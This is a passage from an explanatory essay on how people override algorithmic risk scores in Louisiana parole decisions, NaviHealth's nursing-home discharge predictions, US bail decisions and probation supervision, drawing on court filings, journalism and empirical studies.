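Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, told a Senate committee that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replies that the number of cases before the board fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. This weakens McMath's claim but doesn't refute it, because a board that hears fewer cases may be building up a backlog. Even then, the board could hear low-risk prisoners first without barring the others.

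A better argument for the rule is that people who override scores usually think they have found more exceptions than they have. That justifies limiting the board to a few kinds of fact that anyone can verify, such as severe physical disability, but not ruling out exceptions altogether. The Louisiana Legislature has since made an exception for a different purpose. Its *House Bill No. 208* (2025) lets the board parole certain prisoners for deportation, even without a low rating, if the governor and the local district attorney approve. State officials thought that about 390 prisoners might qualify.

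The constitutional objection concerns people who were already in prison when the law changed. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment retroactively. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the Louisiana law appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners cannot improve their scores by behaving well. The state could answer that parole was always discretionary, and the board's 2020 policy did deny that prisoners had any "right or expectation" of it. But losing any chance of a board vote still leaves a prisoner worse off. ProPublica's and Verite's reports on the law up to May 2026 mention no court case testing this objection.

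### Medical release

Louisiana releases seriously ill prisoners through a separate process, which could work like one of Meehl's stop items. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024), medical parole is for people who cannot do any substantial work because of a permanent impairment, or whose doctors expect them to die within a year. People who cannot leave a bed or chair, or cannot manage daily life without help, may qualify for a furlough to a medical facility. In both cases the board must consider how a prisoner's condition affects the danger he poses, a factor that TIGER apparently leaves out.

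Very few people are released through medical parole or furlough. In 2022, the latest year with public figures, the board approved eight of ten requests for medical parole and all six for furlough, a total of 14 people in a prison population of about 27,000 (FAMM, 2025). Since the board approved most requests, the main obstacle is probably getting a case before it. Prison medical staff and officials have to refer the case, and FAMM, a group that campaigns for sentencing reform, found no procedure for prisoners or their families to apply. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Kentrell Parker was still in the medical ward of the state penitentiary at Angola, more than a decade after a prison football injury paralysed him from the neck down.

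Alexander might have met the test for medical parole, but ProPublica's account mentions no referral. The board also does not usually consider a condition that a prisoner already had at sentencing unless his health has since become much worse. This practice makes sense if the judge took the disability into account at sentencing, but it has no bearing on whether the prisoner is dangerous now.

When the legislature abolished parole for new crimes, it abolished medical parole for them too. In 2026 the Louisiana Legislature passed *House Bill No. 245* (2026), which restores eligibility for medical parole and furlough to people who committed crimes after the change. A second proposal, which legislators were still considering in late May, would let officials release dying prisoners 120 days before their expected death instead of 60. *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions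 more* (Webster and Maldonado, 2026) reports that Gary Westcott, the corrections secretary, told legislators that some of these patients "don't even realize they're in prison". Neither measure would remove the requirement for a low risk rating that caused Alexander to lose his parole hearing.

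## Nursing-home stays: staff told to keep to a predicted discharge date

Case managers at NaviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, had some power to depart from a predicted discharge date, unlike Louisiana's parole board, which cannot override its score. But former employees say that frequently departing from that date could put case managers' jobs at risk.

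Their patients have Medicare Advantage, a form of Medicare (the US public insurance for older and disabled people) in which a private insurer pays the bills. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers. After three days in hospital, this typically includes up to 100 days in a nursing home, as long as the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy. Most disputes are about when that need ends. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in this market, bought NaviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion, and Humana and many regional insurers have also used it. Much of what we know about NaviHealth's methods comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former staff.

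### How nH Predict sets a date

To use NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, a case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software also uses age and living situation. It finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, then estimates the length of stay, gives a target discharge date and forecasts the help the patient will need afterwards. Staff run it in the hospital and again when the patient reaches the nursing home. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that it helped them understand what a patient was likely to need.

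The estimate is based on an average, so it can be far off for an unusual patient. Suppose ten people have identical inputs. Nine recover in 14 days, but the tenth catches pneumonia in the second week and needs 44 days. The average is 17 days, which gives the correct total when multiplied by ten. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, it cuts off only the patient with pneumonia. If nothing in the inputs hinted at pneumonia, no formula using them could have identified that patient on the first day. As the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told STAT, "We cannot know at the admission what will happen later."

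The tool also predicts how long people stay, not how long they need to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in medical algorithms, points out that some past patients left because they could not pay or had poor insurance. Their short stays would make the prediction too short for people who need more care. Other predictions may be too long, because for decades nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as they could. NaviHealth has not said exactly where its data came from, and in 2023 it could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy, so nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

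### Walter, Millam and the patients on intravenous antibiotics

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, go to the toilet or push a walking frame without help. She lived alone. To continue treatment, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care.

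The inputs probably included the state of her shoulder and the fact that she lived alone. They may not have included her allergy, which could well have slowed her recovery. But by day 17 nobody had to estimate the allergy's effect, because anyone could see that she had not recovered. The inputs could not have included that fact, because staff had entered them earlier. A case manager who doubts a discharge date can wait until it comes and look at the patient, while a parole board that doubts a score still has to guess what a prisoner will do.

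Dolores Millam's case was different because the important fact was known early on. She broke her leg in 2020, and after surgery her doctor ordered her to stay off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict predicted a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the 15 days ended, at four o'clock on a Friday, her family learned that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, had stopped paying. Staff were still moving her with a hoist, and she needed help round the clock. Her stay lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000, which a judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full.

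The tool surely had an input for the broken leg, but none of the inputs that Ross and Herman list would record a doctor's order to keep weight off it. The order alone does not settle the case, because some people who must stay off a leg can manage at home with help. An outside reviewer who heard one of Millam's earlier appeals found no medical reason for daily skilled nursing. The judge disagreed, saying she was still "a safety risk", and a therapist had noted that memory problems made it unsafe for her to live independently.

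Patients on intravenous antibiotics are the closest match to Meehl's broken-leg example. The prescription is easy to check and shows when treatment ends, and Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription ran for 16 days beyond day 13. The insurer did not cover those 16 days. In 2021, NaviHealth staff complained in internal messages about the cases of two similar patients, whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave.

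Patients who need intravenous drugs don't always need a nursing home. Some can have the drugs at home, and Medicare pays for a nursing home only if it isn't practical to give the care elsewhere. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, said she could not tell whether the denials were illegal without all the details, though her organisation had won appeals in such cases. But one patient's family had said they weren't comfortable giving the drug themselves, and a 13-day or 17-day average seems to add nothing to that information.

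### How targets discouraged overrides

Under UnitedHealth Group's stated rules, overriding the predicted discharge date to keep a patient in the nursing home should have been easy. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a case manager, or "care coordinator", may approve more care, but only a physician may deny it, after reviewing the patient's own records. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

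The former case managers, however, told Ross and Herman that physicians refused most of their requests to extend a stay. The case managers also had reason not to ask, because in 2022 NaviHealth set them a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected, and in 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so in 2023 ten patients with 100 predicted days between them were meant to stay for a total of less than 101 days.

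That leaves almost no room for a broken-leg case. A patient who needs 16 more days of antibiotics uses up the 1% allowance for 1,600 predicted days, or about 94 patients with predictions of 17 days each. Patients who leave early can make up for this, and the 2023 target did count people who soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. But if the predictions are right on average and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, a case manager who handles 300 patients with 17-day predictions will often miss the target by chance. This will happen more than a third of the time even if each patient stays exactly as long as necessary, so the safest way to meet the target is to avoid asking for extensions.

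Former staff said managers asked them to explain stays that ran past the predicted date, and questioned whether staff who kept extending stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. Late paperwork, which she blamed on her workload, was also a reason. A case manager who had 27 patients at once, and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to gather everything relevant about each.

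Even when case managers recorded a fact, the physician making the decision might not read it. When staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of this complaint and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

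NaviHealth also prepared its staff for arguments with nursing homes. In one training document, it told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should reply that the projection came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is a good one to ask anyone who wants to override a score, and "she is on an intravenous drip until the 29th" is a good answer, but asking only helps if a good answer can change the decision.

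Patients who won an appeal often gained only a few days. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal so that the company could start another review, which nearly always ended in another denial. NaviHealth says that repeated denials can have ordinary causes, such as a family installing a wheelchair ramp. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever, and the next morning his family at first could not wake him. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis.

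These cases became known because something went wrong, and the witnesses were a handful of former employees, so this evidence can't show how often NaviHealth cut people off too early. The evidence for the target is stronger, because the target appears in internal documents and the company does not deny that it existed. NaviHealth says the target was based on company-wide data, was only one of several measures of performance, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The first two points may be true, but the third is a weak defense, because a case manager can only meet a target for total days through decisions about individual patients.

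### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. In a 2026 memorandum, it says the tool helps families and nursing homes plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. Case managers also use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though they may set a different date. Physicians then apply Medicare's criteria to the individual "without relying on nH Predict".

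This may describe the formal procedure accurately, but the tool can still influence the result. If staff schedule the review for the predicted date and have a target for ending stays by then, the prediction determines when they consider ending the stay and makes ending it the easier decision. Two days before the denial in Walter's case, a NaviHealth physician cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. A physician's signature on a denial therefore doesn't guarantee that the physician set the prediction aside. This happened in 2019, under a different insurer and before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, so it doesn't show what UnitedHealth's physicians do now.

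UnitedHealth denied far more claims after it brought in NaviHealth. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), citing a Senate investigation, says its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The nH Predict tool may have contributed, but the company was also standardising staff training and applying its own restrictions on who could enter a nursing home. The plaintiffs’ figures cover all post-acute care, including rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

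### The claim of a 90% error rate

Critics' frequent claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from a lawsuit that two patients' families filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, the families allege that patients who appealed got more than 90% of denials overturned. A similar suit against Humana, the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), makes the same allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to have direct proof.

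Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. Then 90% of the appeals succeeded, but we don't know how many of the 900 denials that nobody appealed were wrong. If none were, the insurer was wrong 9% of the time, and if all were, 99%. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make the true figure lower than 90%, but very sick people without help may give up on strong cases. Losing an appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, since Millam lost twice before she won.

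Even the true share of wrongful denials would not measure the tool's error rate, because it would leave out every patient who went home on the predicted date without a dispute. To measure accuracy, one would compare predictions with how long patients needed to stay. Using their actual stays would make the tool look more accurate than it was, because managers were pressing staff to make stays match the predictions.

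Both suits also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The Humana complaint takes this number from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans that had ended rehabilitation services, up from about 96,000 in 2020. The plaintiffs' 2026 brief also says that over 80% of appealed denials were reversed, but that figure covers requests for prior approval, not decisions to end a stay. The older claim was still circulating in September 2026, when *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) corrected posts that presented it as breaking news.

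### What the courts have decided so far

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the subject. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise. In the Humana case, according to the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a judge in Kentucky let the same two claims go ahead in August 2025, along with claims for fraud and unjust enrichment. One of the plaintiffs there, JoAnne Barrows, had also broken her leg. She alleges that Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks, when she had four weeks left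 on a doctor's order to keep weight off the leg.

The two sides in the UnitedHealth case have since fought mainly over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether the tool had replaced physicians, but a magistrate judge refused in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, then required the company to hand over documents going back to 2017. These include documents on what the tool was for and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians, and records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and the physicians who review stays. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

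The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, because the contract claims do not depend on them. The case may therefore reveal much more about whether managers punished overrides than about how accurate the predictions were.

UnitedHealth got an extension to 29 April to produce the documents. At a hearing on 1 September, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge let the company add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth wants to use it against the plaintiffs' argument that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the clinician review they had been promised. The judge also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence,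 so the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all the affected members.

### Medicare's guidance and state laws

New rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, took effect in January 2024. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explained them to insurers that February. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but it may not end care based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient, and it can stop paying only if the patient no longer needs that level of care at that time. In deciding, the insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. If the patient makes a fast-track appeal, the insurer must prove that ending the care was correct.

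Reassessment is the right remedy for relying on an average, because it takes into account whatever has happened since the staff ran the tool. It would have shown Walter's condition on day 17 and any unfinished course of antibiotics. But the person doing the reassessment must also be free to act on the findings. An insurer could examine every patient on the predicted date, as the guidance requires, and still reward its staff for finding that nearly all of them were ready to leave.

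Little is publicly known about how CMS has enforced the rule. In late 2023 it told STAT that it was looking into the allegations against UnitedHealth and might take action. It planned to audit insurers that together covered 88% of Medicare Advantage members, starting in January 2024. It can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members, but Ross and Herman note that the fines are usually too small to matter much and that such bans are rare. The Minnesota order covers documents about government investigations of nH Predict, so some of the findings may become public through the lawsuit.

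In November 2023, shortly before the audits, NaviHealth loosened one set of restrictions. Its frontline clinicians had not been allowed to approve nursing-home care for certain groups, such as most people who already lived in a nursing home, and had to send those requests to a physician. Managers now told them to use more discretion. The company said an internal review, rather than government scrutiny, had prompted the change. One employee said managers then asked staff to log their approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. A company spokesperson said she knew nothing about the spreadsheet.

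CMS proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. States have gone further. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an AI tool may not base its conclusions solely on data about a group. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws on automated denials in 2025. These laws probably do little for patients like Walter and Millam, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs in Minnesota lost most of their claims for this reason.

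## Bail: how judges' overrides compare with the risk score

American bail judges who receive a risk score can usually ignore it, and they often do. Because judges make many decisions and courts record who later missed a hearing or was rearrested, researchers can study how well overrides turn out. They could not do this with the records from Louisiana's parole board and NaviHealth.

Between arrest and the end of the case, a bail judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment, demand money, or order detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends. The city's score predicts the same two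 things, so a judge who overrides it can't justify the decision by some other purpose, as a judge at sentencing could.

### Why half of the evidence is missing

Judges' decisions determine which outcomes we observe, because we see misconduct only among the defendants they release. This is called the selective-labels problem. If a judge detains a man because of a fact that the score leaves out, she may have prevented a crime or jailed someone harmless, and the court's records will look the same either way.

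If the judge detained people for good reasons that the inputs miss, they were more dangerous than their scores suggest. If we assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, we also assume that the judge had no useful outside facts, and whether she had any is what we want to find out.

The best-known early attempt to deal with this was a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the lenient judges' cases showed how some of the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. In their simulations, choosing whom to release with a machine-learning model could cut crime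 (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%.

The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. A model trained only to copy the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their habits but was consistent from one case to the next. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

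This work compared a new algorithm with judges who did not have it. Angelova and colleagues studied what happens when judges see a score and can overrule it.

### Comparing a judge with the score at the same release rate

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

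The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets which judge, so over many cases the judges see similar mixes of defendants.

Suppose Judge Adams sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 112, or 14%, commit misconduct. To learn whether the score would have done better, we can imagine releasing the 800 defendants with the lowest scores instead. Adams released 720 of those 800, and 90 of the 720 committed misconduct. The other 22 cases came from the 80 people she released despite higher scores. But she detained the remaining 80 low-scoring defendants, so we don't know what they would have done. If none of the 80 would have committed misconduct, the score's misconduct rate is 90 out of 800, or about 11%. If all of them would have, it is 170 out of 800, or about 21%. Adams's 14% lies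 in between, so we can't tell from her cases whether the score would have done better.

Her colleagues' cases can help us estimate the score's misconduct rate, because they were randomly assigned similar defendants. Adams released 90% of her low-scoring defendants, and 12.5% of those committed misconduct. Suppose a stricter colleague released 80% of hers and had a rate of 12%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would have a rate of 13%. We therefore estimate that following the score would result in 104 cases of misconduct among 800 people. Adams had 112, so her overrides added eight cases, or one percentage point.

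The real study fits a line through all 62 judges instead of two. It then repeats this with different cut-offs to compare each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. Defendants released by a strict judge will often commit less misconduct than those released by a lenient one, even if the strict judge is no better at identifying who is risky. A judge who accepts the score's ranking but uses a lower cut-off for release than the designers intended would do exactly as well as the score. The method therefore distinguishes judges who tolerate a different level of risk from those who disagree with the score about who is risky.

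Extending the line to a 100% release rate is the weakest step, since a judge who releases nearly everyone might not exist. In this city, many judges came close to that rate, at least for people with low scores. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and put bounds on the rest, their main result hardly changed.

### Most judges did worse than the score

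Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than following the score would have at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better.

Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. However many people are released at random, their expected misconduct rate is the rate for all defendants, which the researchers put at 14.7%. The rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, about 1,950 more people a year.

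That is true of the rate but not of the number of people who commit misconduct. Judges released 83% of defendants, so a misconduct rate of 15.9% among those released means about 13 people per 100 arrested, while releasing everybody would mean nearly 15. The comparison with chance is also much less certain than the comparison with the score. The 14.7% rate expected by chance has a standard error of one point, almost as large as the gap between it and 15.9%. The share of judges who did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to 97%. The average harm of 2.4 points relative to the score has a standard error of only 0.5.

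How often a judge overrode the score did not predict how well that judge did, and neither did experience, sex, race, party or a law degree. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

### What the better judges did differently

To study the difference, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The "low-skill" group contains every judge with at least a 90% probability of having done worse than the score. The "high-skill" group contains everyone else, probably including some judges who did slightly worse than the score. Even so, the high-skill group as a whole reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the score, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5.

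High-skill and low-skill judges used the score's inputs in much the same way. They released similar shares of people at each score, and both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group using only the inputs. If the two models had made the decisions, the misconduct rates would have been almost identical. But the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups came from something that was not among the inputs.

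Judges receive a written report with the score, and it includes facts that the tool does not use. In an example that the researchers reproduce, the tool recommended release with regular check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering children. A pretrial officer recommended a harsher decision because the defendant seemed to threaten others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. The first two reasons are not among the tool's inputs, but the third partly repeats one, since the tool already counts whether someone is on pretrial release.

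The low-skill judges were less willing than their colleagues to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer, although both facts predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill judges said they gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race. But the survey asked about setting money bail rather than about release in general, and with so few judges these differences are only just larger than chance would explain.

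Low-skill judges also reacted more to other people's crimes. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. The judge hearing the case may well feel that she has learned something the score leaves out, but the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Over the four shifts after such a case, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, most of the extra detentions were of people whom the tool recommended releasing, and release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants but by less than one point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

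The explanation based on outside facts is plausible, but much of the difference between the groups remains unexplained. Adding the facts from the written reports to the models explained about one point of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point shortfall and almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. The reports also omit defendants' finances, so judges who weigh money carefully must get that information elsewhere or guess.

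The better judges' advantage may come partly from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision helps people get to court, a judge who orders it will have less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is no better at predicting who is risky. The method would count this as better prediction, because it assumes that release conditions don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct.

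The study counts defendants as detained if they could not pay money bail, so some "overrides" may be cases where a judge meant to release someone but set bail higher than the defendant could pay.

### What the city's judges had a chance to notice

The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. A prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little. In this court, a judge might not have learned that the burglar with the broken back couldn't walk unless a pretrial officer had written it down. The study is therefore a good test of how judges use a page of extra facts, but it shows little about what they could learn by talking to someone.

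It also measures the combined effect of all a judge's decisions, so the effect of a rare decisive fact can be too small to notice. An override rate of 18% means about 6,800 overrides. Suppose 1% of them, or 68, were true broken-leg cases. Even if every one of those 68 overrides prevented a case of misconduct, together they would lower the misconduct rate among the roughly 31,000 people released by only about 0.2 percentage points. The average harm would still be large, and a reader could wrongly conclude that no override was worth making. Other tests are needed to find out whether experts use facts that a model lacks, and researchers have tried them in emergency rooms and college advising.

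A complete ban on overrides, like Louisiana's for parole, would probably have reduced misconduct in this city if it had kept release rates the same, but it would also have removed whatever the best judges added. Letting only those judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. Skill did persist, however, and a judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second. The researchers suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released, and adding to the algorithm the facts that good judges use. The second suggestion resembles Meehl's stop items, though most of these facts should get far less weight.

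### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,891 bail hearings randomly assigned to take place with or without the judge seeing the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-input score that Multnomah County also uses. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the score, and in about 24% when the judge had.

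Randomisation is another way around selective labels. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, the researchers could estimate whether seeing the score changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself. An error meant either demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or releasing without bail someone who then got into trouble. Showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the error rate. Following the recommendation in every case would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

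But this trial compared the judge and the score at different levels of strictness. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the recommendations, set it in 25%. A stricter rule will require bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants just as well. Local officials choose the level of risk at which the tool recommends bail, and they may have set it too low. The Wisconsin result is a good reason not to follow those recommendations automatically, but it does not show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues tested that more directly by matching release rates.

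In Utah, judges overrode the same score far more often, although they had less chance to observe anything. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in four counties where judges make the first bail decision from electronic files, without a hearing. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge looks up and, for half of the experiment, the score. Judges who saw the score set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46% of all cases, compared with 53% for judges who did not see it. Those who saw it therefore rejected about seven in ten recommendations to release. They released someone against the recommendation in fewer than 6% of cases.

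It is hard to believe that so many cases contained a decisive outside fact, though the officer's account may include important ones. A general preference for cash bail explains the pattern better. People given cash bail despite a recommendation of release were somewhat more likely to be arrested again (14.8%) than people released as recommended (11.8%). The judges may have picked up some real signs of risk, but Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't show what would have happened under a different decision.

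Their main argument is that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but the judge also needs to know what an intervention would change. Some defendants will behave with or without cash bail, and some will get into trouble either way. Cash bail would prevent misconduct by others, and it would make a few defendants more likely to offend. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups, so a fact outside the score can matter even when it leaves the risk unchanged. If a defendant is likely to miss court because he uses a wheelchair and has no transport, the useful response is to arrange transport, but a high score for missing court does not show that he needs it.

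### Recommendations change who gets the blame

Whether a judge acts on a fact outside the score also depends on what happens to the judge if the decision goes wrong. Kentucky's 2011 recommendation against money bail, described earlier, lets researchers study this separately from the scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low- and moderate-risk defendants, whom the recommendation covered, with high-risk defendants, whom it did not.

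The recommendation may not explain all of the 50% rise in decisions to set no money bail, because the same law also required judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges used the scores before the law, Albright looked at decisions around the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Any jump in decisions there shows that judges were using the labels. By this measure, they used them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the high-risk boundary.

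A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, but still became about 15 percentage points more likely to set no money bail. This fits Albright's view that judges were responding to a change in who would share the blame for a mistake.

The same reasoning gives judges a worrying incentive to ignore facts outside the score. Suppose the score recommends detention, but the judge knows that the defendant can barely move. If she releases him and he offends, she takes all the blame. If she detains him, she has followed the recommendation, and nobody will ever see that he would have been harmless. Selective labels thus protect judges from criticism for needless detention, as well as making research difficult.

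Elections provide some evidence that judges respond to this kind of pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after it. Misconduct hardly changed over the same period. Defendants were no more dangerous in those weeks, so the judges were probably responding to the risk of bad publicity.

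### Probation and parole officers mostly override upwards

Officers who supervise people after conviction face a similar imbalance, and their overrides mostly raise the risk level. In the federal probation data described earlier, fewer than 1% of the 27,480 overrides lowered it. A decisive fact such as blindness or paralysis would usually be a reason to lower the level, so such facts would have accounted for very few overrides even if officers had used every one they knew.

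The federal finding that officers' changes made predictions worse is typical. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools for adult and young offenders. Among people whose level an officer had changed, the original levels scored 0.674 for predictive accuracy and the officers' levels scored 0.593, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. Closer supervision may explain part of the drop, as it may in the federal data.

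That excuse works less well when officers lower a risk level. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and predictions for the overridden group still got worse. But the groups were small, and the result combines raised and lowered risk levels, so it doesn't show how accurate the lowered ones were.

Georgia's parole data come closer to answering that. Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter supervision reduced reoffending. They also examined the 941 parolees, out of 8,352 near a boundary between levels, for whom officers chose a lower level than the score recommended, and found no significant effect on reoffending. Officers may have known which parolees could manage with less supervision, or the extra supervision may have done little for such people anyway. Either way, the state saved officers' time without a detectable increase in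 reoffending.

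## Child-protection hotlines: workers who know more than the score

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city learned little beyond what was in a written report. Workers on a child-protection hotline hear from callers what is happening to a child, which the records often lack. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, the workers also see a score.

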